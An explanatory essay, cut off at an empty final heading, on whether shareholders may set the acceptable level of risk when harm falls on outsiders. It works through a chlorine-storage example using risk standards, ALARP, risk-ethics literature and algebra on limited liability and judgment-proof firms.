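# Whether shareholders may set the acceptable level of risk when the harm falls on others

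## Who decides how much risk a company takes?

A company that stores chlorine, flies aircraft or takes deposits can make disasters rarer, but it cannot rule them out, so someone has to decide how much danger is acceptable. Company law gives that decision to the board of directors, who act for the shareholders, the people and funds that own the company's shares. But the harm can fall on people who own no shares and never agreed to the risk, such as families living beside a chlorine plant. Economists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether shareholders may set the acceptable level of risk for these people. The question has recently come up again over frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems), because the companies that build it set their own limits on risk.

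### The basic terms

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares two definitions of risk that risk managers use. ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. Suppose a chemical works keeps a large tank of chlorine next to a housing estate. A fall in the price of chlorine is a risk only under ISO 31000. A leak that would kill residents is a risk under Guide 51 whatever it costs the company, but under ISO 31000 it counts only so far as it affects the company's objectives, which may or may not include keeping the residents alive. The Guide 51 definition is therefore the right one for harm to outsiders.

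A risk threshold is a limit, fixed in advance, on the probability and severity of harm that a company or public authority will accept. For the chlorine works it might be one chance in 100,000 a year of a release that kills anyone beyond the fence. Some thresholds limit the risk to any one person and others limit total deaths among everyone nearby, and a works can meet one kind while exceeding the other. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) classes thresholds as one kind of risk acceptance criteria, the conditions under which an organisation treats a risk as acceptable. Other criteria include rules that the works must use the best available technology or that the residents must have consented. According to DNV's *Risk criteria* (2017), a guide from a firm that advises on industrial safety, the number in a threshold is ultimately the organisation's own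 judgement, which technical advice can guide but not determine.

Risk appetite is the amount and type of risk an organisation is willing to take to pursue its own objectives. The board of the works might accept swings of £5 million a year in profit from chlorine prices but refuse to borrow in foreign currency. Koessler and colleagues note that the term sometimes also refers to a company's thresholds on business risks. When the term is applied to lost lives instead of lost profit, it is easy to miss that someone else now bears the loss.

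An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it and is not reflected in what the deciders pay or receive. The danger the tank poses to residents is an externality if the company pays them nothing for it. A third party is someone exposed to a company's risk who neither owns the company nor has a contract with it covering that risk. Residents of the estate are third parties, but a fitter at the works is not if his employment contract covers the dangers of the job. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's further debts, including damages to victims. If a leak does £200 million of harm and the company has only £50 million, the shareholders lose their investment and the residents go without the other £150 million, unless an insurer or the state pays it.

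### From the shareholder to the shift manager

For most purposes, shareholders' role in running a company is limited to electing its directors. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, which governs a large share of big American companies, the board manages the business or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The law text on Open Casebook calls it a mistake to think that shareholders run the business they own. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, likewise says that directors manage the company while the stockholders' money is at risk. Stockholders must consent to some major transactions, such as mergers, as Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way* explains. But setting an acceptable yearly probability of a chlorine release is an ordinary business decision, and shareholders almost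 never vote on such numbers.

Managers usually propose a company's risk appetite, and the board approves it. Britain's Financial Reporting Council, which writes the governance code for listed companies, describes this process in its non-binding *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024). Managers recommend a risk appetite, the board approves it, and the company communicates it to the people who have to work within it. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, gives a more detailed account in its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), written for banks, insurers and similar firms. Under these principles, the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer draft the risk appetite together, and the board approves it. The executives then divide the total into limits for each line of business, whose heads must report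 breaches upwards, and internal auditors check the whole arrangement. The Financial Stability Board also observed that at some institutions senior managers approve the statement and the board only "notes" it. Boards that approve the statement themselves tend to understand it better, and the principles advise supervisors to check board minutes for signs that the board approved it without scrutiny.

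The chain of decisions at the chlorine works might start with a board paper that rules out major releases. The operations department would then turn that into an inspection interval and a maximum fill level. The chain would end with a shift manager deciding whether to keep the plant running with a faulty gas sensor.

The concern passed down the chain is mostly about the company's own losses. The FRC advises boards to treat risks as "principal risks" if they might threaten the company's business model, future performance, solvency, liquidity or reputation. Under the banking principles, firms generally express their limits relative to earnings, capital and liquidity. Companies using such a system do account for a leak that kills residents, but in terms of the lawsuits, fines or bad publicity that might follow.

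Directors have legal reasons to keep that focus. Miller (2023) thinks it perfectly clear that the duty of loyalty requires Delaware directors always to aim sincerely at shareholders' long-term value. British law has softer wording. Section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires directors to promote the success of the company "for the benefit of its members as a ..." (the members are the shareholders), and in doing so to have regard to employees, suppliers, customers and the community. The official notes to the Act call this "enlightened shareholder value".

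Directors who want to protect outsiders can usually do so. Delaware courts defer to the business judgement of directors who act loyally and carefully, and a board that spends heavily on a safer tank can nearly always argue that it avoided lawsuits or protected the company's reputation. But directors may also choose not to protect outsiders. A British director owes the section 172 duty to the company, so a resident of the estate cannot sue to enforce it. So when people say that shareholders set a company's risk, they mostly mean that directors and managers set it on the shareholders' behalf and measure it by the shareholders' losses.

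Sometimes a shareholder does decide how much risk a company takes. A founder who keeps a class of shares with extra votes can choose the whole board and, through it, set the company's limits on risk. Mark Zuckerberg has held most of the votes at Meta this way while owning a much smaller part of the company. Ordinary shareholders can also propose resolutions on risk, though in the United States these are usually requests that the board may decline. In 2017, about 62 per cent of the votes cast at ExxonMobil were in favour of a request, which the board opposed, for a report on how climate policy would affect the company's business. Even that request was about risk to ExxonMobil rather than harm the company might cause to others. In Britain, the standard articles of association let shareholders instruct the directors, but only with three quarters of the votes.

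### What a company can survive and what it owes

Risk-management standards contain two different criteria for an acceptable risk, and Ziosi and colleagues find both in IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment techniques. Risk-bearing capacity is how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. The ALARP principle requires an organisation to reduce safety risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". IEC 31010 offers guidance on selecting and applying techniques (IEC, 2019), so a company using it still has to work out which criterion suits the harm in question.

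Capacity is a fact about the company. Airmic's *Risk Appetite*, a guide for corporate risk managers, describes it as the ability to absorb risk without damage to the organisation's objectives. For a bank, the Financial Stability Board counts obligations to depositors, customers and other stakeholders among the constraints on capacity. This takes some outsiders' interests into account, but capacity still depends mainly on the company's resources. Doubling the chlorine company's capital would let it bear a much larger loss without making the people who live by the fence any safer.

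ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") starts from the risk to the people exposed. DNV describes the usual scheme as having three regions: unacceptable risk at the top, acceptable risk at the bottom, and a wide middle where the organisation has to keep reducing the risk. Regulators in some industries set numerical boundaries between the regions. Within the middle region, British law treats a precaution as reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

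A risk can be well within a company's risk-bearing capacity and still fail ALARP, as some invented figures show. Suppose the chlorine company has £1 billion of capital. Its engineers put the chance of a major release at one in 1,000 a year, and expect such a release to kill 30 residents and cost the company £20 million in damages, fines and repairs. The company could easily bear that loss, which is 2 per cent of its capital. Now suppose an automatic shut-off valve, which costs £500,000 and lasts 20 years, would cut the chance to one in 10,000 a year. Over its life the valve lowers the chance of a release by about 1.8 percentage points (0.0009 × 20). On average that saves 0.54 lives and saves the company £360,000, which is less than the valve costs. The valve therefore costs about £930,000 for each death prevented, while British government appraisals value preventing a death at roughly £2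 million. That cost is nowhere near grossly disproportionate, so the works fails ALARP without the valve.

It can also go the other way: a studio that stakes all its capital on one film endangers its own survival and nobody's life.

Some companies use both measures. Rio Tinto's *Risk management standard* ties the mining group's risk appetite to its objectives, its values and the law, and requires health and safety risks to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Risk managers have not entirely agreed on how a company should measure its own risk appetite. A consultation paper on *risk appetite and risk tolerance* invited comments on whether shareholder value was an appropriate measure for quoted companies, or whether there were better ones. ALARP also has a gap, because a works can satisfy it without any resident having heard of the hazard. The company's engineers usually make the first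 estimate of both the danger and the cost of reducing it.

### Who can bargain and who can leave

Standards bodies have drawn up long lists of the people a product may affect. Ziosi and colleagues cite one for self-driving cars, from the standard IEEE 7010, that includes drivers, pedestrians, taxicab unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. Such a list helps identify who might be harmed, but it doesn't separate drivers, who chose the car, from pedestrians, who didn't. For deciding whether shareholders may set the acceptable level of risk, it is more useful to sort people by whether they can bargain over the terms of a risk or avoid it.

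| Group | Can they bargain over the risk? | Can they leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Yes, through the price they pay for shares and their votes for directors | Usually, by selling |
| Lenders | Yes, through interest, collateral and loan conditions | When the loan ends, or by selling the debt |
| Workers | Partly, through wages and unions, if they know the danger | Yes, at the cost of the job |
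| Customers | Partly, through price and contract terms | Yes, if another supplier exists and they know the danger |
| Neighbours | Seldom, beyond planning objections and lawsuits | Only by moving |
| Taxpayers | Only through elections | Hardly, short of emigrating |
| Future people | No | No |

A bankrupt company may owe money to both its lenders and its neighbours. The lenders considered the risk of bankruptcy beforehand and charged interest for it, but the neighbours were paid nothing to bear it. Moving away is a poor remedy for them, because buyers who know about the tank will offer less for their homes.

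Workers and customers fall in between, and their exact position depends on what they know. Only a fitter who has heard about the faulty sensor can ask for more pay, refuse the shift or quit because of it. Contracts also cover only some risks. A water company that buys chlorine has agreed terms on purity and delivery, but if the gas cloud reaches its offices, it is as much a third party as the estate. One person can appear in several rows, most often as a resident whose pension fund holds the shares.

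When the company cannot pay, taxpayers pay for hospital care, the clean-up of abandoned sites or the rescue of a bank. The Financial Stability Board wrote its principles to help reduce moral hazard at the largest financial institutions, which is the temptation to take more risk when somebody else will cover the loss. Voters can demand rules against this, but elections are years apart and each covers hundreds of issues.

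Companies could narrow some of these gaps by consulting people before setting a risk limit, and many risk frameworks recommend this. Ziosi and colleagues report that, for AI systems, systematic methods of consultation remain limited or underused. Companies cannot consult future people at all. If solvents from a factory seep into the groundwater, the people who drink it in 2090 will have had no chance to object, and the company may have dissolved long before they fall ill.

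## Why is the same risk acceptable to one party and not to another?

Suppose the country's finance minister and a shareholder who owns a tenth of the company find the risk from the chlorine works acceptable, but a fitter who maintains the tank and a woman who lives on the estate do not. They may disagree because they stand to gain or lose different things, have different evidence, or hold different values. The reason matters because better information can settle a dispute about evidence but doesn't help a neighbour who already knows what the tank could do to her.

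### Stakes, evidence and values

The parties could disagree simply because they stand to gain and lose different things. Suppose, as before, that the works has one chance in 1,000 a year of a major release, which would kill 30 residents and cost the company £20 million. If the works earns £4 million a year, the owner's tenth of the profit is £400,000, and his share of the average yearly accident cost is £2,000. If 3,000 people live on the estate, the neighbour faces about one chance in 100,000 a year of dying in a release, and she gets nothing for it. The fitter's job puts him closer to the tank than anyone, but he would lose his wage if the works closed. The finance minister lives far away and collects the company's taxes. She also has to consider every other works in the country, and if there are 200 like this one, she should expect a release about once every five years, whereas the owner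 will probably never see one at his.

The four may also know different things. Suppose the company's engineers got their figure by multiplying the chance of a serious leak (one in 50 a year) by the chance that the gas sensor then fails to raise the alarm (one in 20). The fitter knows that the sensor is already broken. Until someone repairs it, the chance of a major release is one in 50 a year, which is 20 times the figure in the board's papers and the minister's briefing. The neighbour may not know that the tank exists. Workers may also be unaware of the risks they face. *The risks of new technology* points out that people who handle farm chemicals may not know that the chemicals are toxic, and that the harm can take decades to show.

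Even if all four have read the same file and agree on who gains what, they could still disagree because they may apply different rules. Hermansson (2005) describes three. A finance minister is likely to use the standard one, which accepts a risk if its total benefit exceeds its total cost. The neighbour may think she has a right not to have her life endangered for someone else's profit, however large the total. The fitter may care most about whether the workforce and the estate had a fair say. *Risk Ethics* notes that adding up the total makes no moral distinction between exposing yourself to a danger and exposing someone else to it. Whether rights or consent should limit the adding-up has long been disputed.

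In a real argument, the three reasons are usually mixed together. *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* recommends that committee members reviewing medical research state how much weight they give each benefit and harm, so that they can see exactly where they differ. If the owner of the chlorine works and the neighbour did the same, they would see whether they disagree about the odds of a leak or about how much the neighbour's safety should count.

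### Kaplan and Garrick on observers and options

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave risk analysts a definition that helps to locate each kind of disagreement. A risk analysis, in their account, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the full set of them:

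R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

Kaplan and Garrick illustrate the role of evidence with a case from Los Angeles, where some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching for his mail carried no risk, while anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. Kaplan and Garrick conclude that risk is relative to the observer, and that any supposed "absolute risk" is somebody else's perceived risk.

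Kaplan and Garrick treat probability as a measure of what someone knows, and they hold that two rational people with identical evidence must assess the risk identically. This is a much narrower claim than that acceptable risk is a matter of taste. It implies that the fitter and the board should agree on the risk as soon as he reports the broken sensor. Agreement may be harder to reach in practice, because people also have to judge how far to trust the experts. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* argues that a rational decision-maker should allow for experts' mistakes. If the neighbour sees a 10 per cent chance that the engineers are wrong, and thinks the true figure would then be one in 50, she can rationally estimate the risk at about one in 345 a year, roughly three times the company's figure.

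In the definition, the damage, *x*, represents what each party could lose. The owner might record "£20 million" and the neighbour "30 dead". Kaplan and Garrick allow several types of damage in one analysis, so a complete analysis would include both. Ranking one set of triplets against another requires value judgements.

Kaplan and Garrick write that "Considered in isolation, no risk is acceptable!" They argue that a rational person takes a risk only for its benefits, and refuses it if the same benefit is available with less risk or if a small expense would reduce the risk. Such a person lists the options and chooses the one with the best mix of cost, benefit and risk. Only the risk of that option is acceptable, even if other options carry smaller risks. On this view, the owner has to compare the works with and without the £500,000 shut-off valve. He cannot defend running the works without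 it by saying that one in 1,000 is a small number. Vatn's *A discussion of the acceptable risk problem* reports the same idea from a book by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, which says that people accept the decision and never the risk in itself.

This advice works well for someone who both pays the costs and receives the benefits. Kaplan and Garrick have the decision-maker ask "What are my options?", and the answer depends on who is asking. The owner can fit the valve, leave things as they are or sell his shares. The neighbour can stay or sell her house at a loss. The minister might consider closing the works and importing chlorine by rail, which would move the danger to people living beside the line. Each could follow the method correctly and end up with a different acceptable risk. And if a rational person accepts risk only in return for benefits, a neighbour who receives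 none has no reason to accept this one. Vatn, writing about Norwegian oil platforms, acknowledges that society, employees and management have different interests, and then explains how management should decide.

### Starr's thousandfold difference

The owner chose to take a risk on the chlorine works and the neighbour did not. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much that difference matters. He assumed that national accident records show the balance of risk and benefit a society has accepted, and that this balance is stable enough to guide later decisions. For each activity he compared deaths per hour of exposure with a yearly benefit in dollars. He measured the benefit by what people spent on the activity if they chose it, as with skiing, and by what it added to their income if they could hardly avoid it. He concluded that the public will accept voluntary risks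 roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also suggested that the acceptable risk is roughly proportional to the cube of the benefit.

These numbers did not hold up well when Otway and Cohen (1975) refitted Starr's data in *Revealed Preferences*. Starr's ratio was the gap between two curves, and they found that the involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation (though most people would say they choose to fly), electric power and natural hazards. Starr had given natural hazards no benefit, so their position along the benefit axis was arbitrary. Without that point, risk in the best fit rose with about the sixth power of benefit for involuntary activities, compared with a power of 1.8 for voluntary ones. Curves with such different slopes cross, so no single ratio separates them.

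The benefits were also hard to estimate. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income depended on it. Otway and Cohen started from the output of the utility industries instead and got about $100. They claimed only that reasonable assumptions could move the points a long way, not that their own figure was right.

A more basic objection is that people act on what they believe about a risk, while accident records contain only the deaths that occurred. In 1978 Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues avoided this problem by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say how safe each ought to be. The respondents thought most of the existing risks were too high. If they were at all typical, Starr had counted as accepted many risks that people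 were merely enduring. The respondents would tolerate more risk from beneficial activities and from voluntary ones, as Starr had said, but they also cared whether a risk was familiar, controllable or dreaded.

Members of one civic organisation are a poor sample of a nation, but when psychologists repeated the study almost 40 years later with a diverse group of US residents, they found practically the same ranking of risks, and dread had more influence than before. So there is decent evidence that people hold imposed risks to a stricter standard, but no reliable multiplier for converting the owner's limit into one the neighbour would accept. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, reviewed the research of the time and doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold.

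### Who is exposed, who decides and who benefits

In a 2007 model illustrated with railway examples, the philosophers Hélène Hermansson and Sven Ove Hansson consider not only whether a risk is voluntary, but also who is exposed to it, who decides on it and who benefits from it. One person can have several of these roles. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), Hansson adds that an analyst should look for ethically problematic combinations of roles.

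The table applies the model's seven questions to the chlorine works, whose owners both decide (through the board) and benefit. For comparison, it also covers a climbing club whose members vote on which ropes to buy, and so have all three roles.

| Question | Climbing club | Chlorine works |
|---|---|---|
| How far do those exposed benefit? | Fully, since they do the climbing | Hardly, unless they work there or hold shares |
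| Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair? | Yes, each member has a share of both | Doubtful, since owners get the profit and residents the danger |
| Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair? | No need | Yes, through the valve or payments to residents |
| How far do those exposed decide? | By majority vote | Through planning objections and elections |
| Do they have the relevant information? | Yes, they can inspect the ropes | No, only staff know about the sensor |
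| Are there people whom nobody can inform or include? | No | Yes, small children and future residents |
| Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure? | Only as a member who also uses the ropes | Yes |

Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, apply these questions to a new type of small nuclear reactor, which a company might buy to supply its own factories or data centres. They treat the last question as a test of whether the public can trust the decision-maker. They also propose rewriting the International Atomic Energy Agency's first safety principle, which now gives the prime responsibility for safety to whoever is responsible for the facility. Their version would give it to those who benefit from the facility and decide to start it. They are more careful about compensation, because residents may see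 money as a bribe, and suggest benefits in kind instead.

A "yes" to the last question does not by itself show that a company is acting wrongly. A bakery's owners benefit from delivery vans that put pedestrians at risk, and hardly anyone thinks the bakery should close. The model also does not define fairness or provide a way to weigh the answers against one another. It does help show how much weight the owner's approval deserves as evidence. Because he receives the profit and lives nowhere near the fence, other people have good reason to check the board's figures before relying on them, though the figures may be right.

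### Accepted and acceptable

A risk is accepted if people put up with it, and acceptable if they ought to. People can accept an unacceptable risk, as motorists and governments did for decades while lead in petrol was damaging children's brains. They can also refuse an acceptable one, such as the risk from chlorine in drinking water. A town that bans chlorine from its waterworks without using another disinfectant may get typhoid.

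Starr's programme conflated these two ideas, since he hoped that past accident records could help a country decide how much risk to allow from new technology. A company does something similar when it points out that nobody on the estate has complained in 20 years. The silence may mean only that the residents have never heard of the tank or cannot afford to move. Even if they know about it and put up with it, that does not settle whether they should have to. *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications* (Rogers, Entwistle and Carter, 2019) discusses an approach of Hansson's that treats people's acceptance as one factor among several, alongside the fairness of the distribution and how much influence people have over their own exposure. *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes Hansson's own test, which is that the exposure must belong to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage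 of the person exposed.

### Is any verdict better than another?

Even if acceptability varies with the observer, some judgments are clearly better than others when observers have different evidence. The variation alone is therefore no reason to let the owner's judgment stand. The man at the mailbox was about to make a mistake because he didn't know about the snake, and he would have been grateful for a warning. A board that approves the risk without knowing about the broken sensor is in the same position.

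Different stakes can explain why two parties disagree about a risk without showing that both are justified. The owner may mean that the risk is acceptable for him, and the neighbour that it is unacceptable for her. These statements can both be true, just as a sale can be good for the seller and bad for the buyer, but neither settles whether the works should keep running as it is. If the owner means that the residents ought to bear the risk, he needs a reason other than his dividend, one that takes account of what they stand to lose. If he changed his mind on being offered the house next to the fence, that would suggest he had considered only his own position. The neighbour's judgement can fail in the same way if she ignores the fitter's job and the towns that depend on the chlorine for clean water.

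The relativist has a much stronger case about values. Suppose the company can store its chlorine in one large tank, with one chance in 10,000 a year of a release that kills 300 people, or in many small ones, with one chance in 100 of a release that kills three. Either way, the average is 0.03 deaths a year. Kaplan and Garrick say that such risks are clearly different but that neither is simply bigger. To rank them, someone has to decide how much worse it is for 300 people to die together than for three to die on each of 100 occasions, and no measurement of the tanks will settle that. *Thick Concepts in Practice*, a thesis on the ethics of risk, goes further, arguing that the concept of risk cannot be reduced to probability and harm at all. A philosopher at Stockholm University argues that even the strength of a person's right against being put at risk depends on that person's own attitude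 to risk. The relativist can therefore say that the four observers might share all their evidence, count everyone's stakes and still disagree without anyone having made an error.

This reply is good, and it probably shows that more than one verdict on the chlorine works can be reasonable, but not that all of them are. A verdict that considers only the company's losses fails under each of the three rules that Hermansson describes, because it leaves the residents' deaths out of the total, ignores any rights they have, and gives them no say. The argument from Stockholm is also awkward for the owner, because if the strength of the neighbour's right depends on her attitude to risk, his own willingness to face the danger is irrelevant.

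Thoroughgoing relativism would not help the shareholders, even though a relativist could deny that a verdict has to take everyone into account. If no verdict is better than any other, theirs is no better than the neighbour's, and their limit applies to her only because company law happens to leave the decision with their board.

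## How far does a shareholder's threshold differ from one that counts every loss?

The owner of the chlorine works and his neighbour disagreed partly because they would lose different things in a leak. Simple algebra can measure that difference using two thresholds. The shareholder threshold is the highest chance of an accident at which a project still benefits its shareholders, and the social threshold is the highest chance at which it still does more good than harm in total.

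Suppose an American company with $1 billion in assets is considering building a large chlorine storage site beside a city. If nothing goes wrong over the life of the site, the shareholders will make $100 million. The waterworks that buy the chlorine and the people who drink the water may benefit too, because clean water is worth more to them than they pay for it. A major release would kill 5,000 people. At $10 million a death, the harm would be $50 billion, and the company could pay only $1 billion of it.

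### The two thresholds

Let G be the shareholders' profit, B the benefit to outsiders, D the harm to outsiders, A the company's assets and p the probability of an accident over the life of the store. Without an accident the shareholders gain G. After an accident the company hands its assets to the victims, so the shareholders lose A. On average the store pays for them if

(1 − p)G − pA > 0, which means p < G / (G + A)

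With the figures above, the shareholder threshold is 100/1,100, or 9.1 per cent.

The social threshold adds up everybody's gains and losses. The $1 billion in compensation drops out of this sum, because the victims receive what the shareholders lose, but the whole of the harm stays in:

(1 − p)(G + B) − pD > 0, which means p < (G + B) / (G + B + D)

If outsiders gain nothing from the store, the social threshold is 100/50,100, or 0.2 per cent, and the shareholders would accept about 45 times as much risk. If outsiders gain $900 million, the social threshold rises to 1,000/51,000, or 1.96 per cent. If the true chance of a release is 5 per cent, then even with that gain to outsiders, the shareholders would on average make $45 million while everyone together, including them, would on average lose $1.55 billion.

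The two thresholds are equal when outsiders gain $4.9 billion. If they gain more than that, the shareholders are too cautious.

### What the formulas assume

The calculation depends on these assumptions:

- The company either builds the store or does not, and everyone agrees on the probability and the amounts.
- An accident happens in full or not at all.
- Both the profit and the benefit to outsiders disappear if there is an accident.
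- If the company does not build, nobody gains or loses anything.
- The company has no debts and no insurance, its assets survive the accident, and all of them go to the victims.
- Courts always hold the company liable for the full harm, however careful it was.
- Shareholders lose nothing beyond the assets and the profit, and the directors act only for them.
- Everyone is risk-neutral, so a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 billion is exactly as bad as losing $10 million for certain.
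- A dollar counts the same whoever receives it, and deaths can be valued in dollars.

The third assumption matters little. If the waterworks kept their benefit even after an accident, the social threshold would be (G + B) / (G + D), or 2.00 per cent instead of 1.96. The benefit at which the two thresholds are equal would fall from $4.9 billion to about $4.5 billion.

The assumption of risk-neutrality matters more. If the city regards the death of 5,000 people at once as twice as bad as its dollar value, the social threshold falls to about 1 per cent. Friehe (2007) shows in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* that risk aversion may also lead some people who could not pay in full for the harm they might do to spend more on precautions than people who could.

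The last assumption is a moral one, that a risk is acceptable if total benefits exceed total costs. This is the first of Hermansson's three rules, and the social threshold follows from it. A resident who thinks she has a right not to be endangered for other people's gain could reject the store even at 0.1 per cent.

### Harm beyond what the company can pay

When the harm to outsiders, D, exceeds the company's assets, A, the shareholders' formula includes A but not D, so further harm makes no difference to the shareholders. When the company can pay for all the harm, D replaces A in the formula, and the shareholders respond to every extra dollar of harm.

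| Harm in an accident | Shareholder threshold | Social threshold if outsiders gain nothing | Social threshold if outsiders gain $900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 16.7% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| $1 billion | 9.1% | 9.1% | 50% |
| $5 billion | 9.1% | 1.96% | 16.7% |
| $50 billion | 9.1% | 0.2% | 1.96% |
| $500 billion | 9.1% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

Economists call people judgment-proof if they own too little to pay the full damages. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000, who will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Shavell (2005) notes that when assets cover the harm, people undertake an activity only if its benefits to them exceed the expected harm. This is why the second and third columns agree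 in the first two rows.

The American asbestos company Manville shows how little victims may receive when a company runs out of money. According to Hou's *Limited Liability* (2023), Manville concealed the dangers of asbestos for decades and faced more than 16,500 lawsuits by 1982. It set up a compensation fund of over $2 billion, but by 2019 the fund was paying successful claimants only 5.1 per cent of the value of their claims, and no shareholder was personally liable for the rest.

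Shavell points out that judgment-proof companies also have too little reason to be careful once they have decided to go ahead. Suppose a better valve would cut the chance of a release by a tenth of a percentage point. That is worth $1.1 million to the shareholders (0.001 × $1.1 billion) but $51 million to everyone together, if outsiders gain $900 million from the store. A board acting only for shareholders would reject the valve if it cost $5 million. It would pay nothing for a water curtain that cut the harm from $50 billion to $5 billion without making a release less likely, because a release would ruin the company either way.

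In some cases, though, a company that expects an accident to bankrupt it may buy too much safety. Shavell's model treats care as effort, but real precautions usually cost money, and money spent on a valve is no longer there for victims to claim. The company is therefore paying for the valve partly with the victims' compensation. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this overspending can never happen with precautions that only reduce the size of the harm, such as the water curtain.

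*Limited Liability through the Lens of Expected Value Analysis* (Bakker and de Weijs, 2025) gives two numerical examples of the same mechanism. In one, limited liability lets shareholders pass risk to the company's creditors, and in the other it lets them pass costs to society. The paper introduces expected value with roulette, which can also illustrate the effect of limited liability. A gambler who bets $100 on red, on a wheel with a single zero, loses $2.70 on average. If $90 of the stake is an interest-free loan that he repays only if he wins, he gains about $43.50 on average and the lender loses about $46.20. Their combined average loss is still $2.70, but the gambler now has good reason to bet.

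### Borrowing and risk-shifting

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, explain why large companies do not finance themselves almost entirely by borrowing. Nobody will lend $100 million to a firm whose owner has put in $10,000, because the owner would be tempted by investments with a small chance of a large return. If one succeeded, he would keep most of the gain, and if it failed, the lenders would bear most of the loss. Jensen and Meckling compare this to playing poker with borrowed money when your own liability is very small.

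Economists call this risk-shifting. In Jensen and Meckling's model, a firm can choose between two projects with the same cost and total value, but one has more variable returns. The owner promises lenders the steadier project, sells them bonds and then switches to the other. The switch makes his shares more valuable and the bonds less valuable by the same amount, because the shares work like an option. If the firm does well, he pays off the bonds and keeps the rest, and if it does badly, he walks away.

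Suppose a company owes $50 million. A project certain to pay $60 million leaves $10 million for the shareholders. A project with an even chance of paying $120 million or nothing has the same average return, but it is worth $35 million to the shareholders and only $25 million to the lenders. The shareholders would even prefer a one-in-five chance of $200 million to the certain $60 million, because that chance is worth $30 million to them, although its average return is only $40 million.

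Borrowing can raise the shareholder threshold for the chlorine store in the same way. Suppose lenders provided $800 million of the company's $1 billion before anyone proposed the store. The shareholders have only $200 million to lose, so their threshold rises to 100/300, or 33 per cent. Jensen and Meckling point out that lenders who foresee such risk-taking will pay less for the debt. If the lenders know about the store before they lend, and expect the victims' much larger claims to leave them almost nothing, they will charge enough interest to cover their expected loss, which brings the shareholder threshold back to about 9.1 per cent.

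The shareholder threshold falls no further, because lenders charge the company for their own losses and nobody charges it for the residents' losses. The residents are rather like lenders with $49 billion at risk, except that they were never asked and receive no interest. Lenders whose loans are secured on the company's property may not charge for the accident at all, because they would usually be repaid before the victims. The threshold would then stay at 33 per cent, however much the lenders knew. According to an encyclopedia entry on FindLaw, victims may benefit from lenders' efforts to limit a firm's risk. For example, a bank that insists on working gas sensors to protect its loan also protects the city, though it has no reason to spend more on them than the loan justifies.

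### Other things that move the shareholders' figure

Several other changes to the assumptions can raise or lower the shareholder threshold. The table shows each one applied separately to the original example. The social threshold, which assumes outsiders gain $900 million, stays close to 1.96 per cent in every case.

| Change to the example | Shareholder threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 9.1% |
| The company has already paid out $500 million in dividends | 16.7% |
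| Courts hold the company liable in only one case out of four | 28.6% |
| An accident also destroys future profits worth $3 billion | 2.4% |
| A sole owner gives losses three times as much weight as gains | 3.2% |

Dividends matter because victims can claim only what is still in the company. Simkovic (2018), in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown*, describes how investors can take profits out of a dangerous business as it earns them, leaving less for anyone it later harms.

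A company is most likely to escape blame when an illness has many possible causes. Hou imagines 800 companies in Chicago emitting fine particles. A resident who develops emphysema may be unable to show which company was responsible, or even that the particles caused the disease. Simkovic notes that people inside an industry also tend to learn of a danger before the public does. Many tobacco company scientists believed in the 1950s that smoking was harmful, yet the industry was still denying in 1999 that anyone had proved it. By the time victims can prove their case, investors may have taken most of the money out of the company.

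Concern for reputation can narrow the difference. If a release would drive away customers and end a profitable business, shareholders would lose its future profits as well as its assets, and their threshold may come close to one that counts every loss. But a share price cannot fall below zero, so once an accident is bad enough to destroy the business, shareholders lose no more from the damage to its reputation if 5,000 people die than if 500 do.

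How much shareholders mind a loss depends on what else they own. A founder whose whole fortune is in the company may refuse a gamble that pays on average. An investor with a thousandth of her savings in it has little reason to refuse, since gains elsewhere will probably make up for the loss. The assumption of risk-neutrality therefore fits a large listed company better than a family firm. Simkovic allows that limited liability may sometimes only offset investors' excessive caution, without making them take too much risk.

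Managers cannot spread their careers over 50 companies, so fear of losing their jobs can make them more cautious than their shareholders would like. Managers who already expect to be dismissed feel less of that fear. *Risking Other People's Money* models managers who can raise short-term profits by exposing the firm to a small chance of disaster. Investors can discourage this by paying managers more, but they also have to cut rewards after poor results to stop managers shirking. Managers who are doing badly therefore take the disaster risk even under the best available contract. A large bonus for managers whose firm survives can help if investors can later recognise the conditions that would have caused a disaster, but managers with very weak results lose their chance of the bonus.

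### When the owners are too cautious

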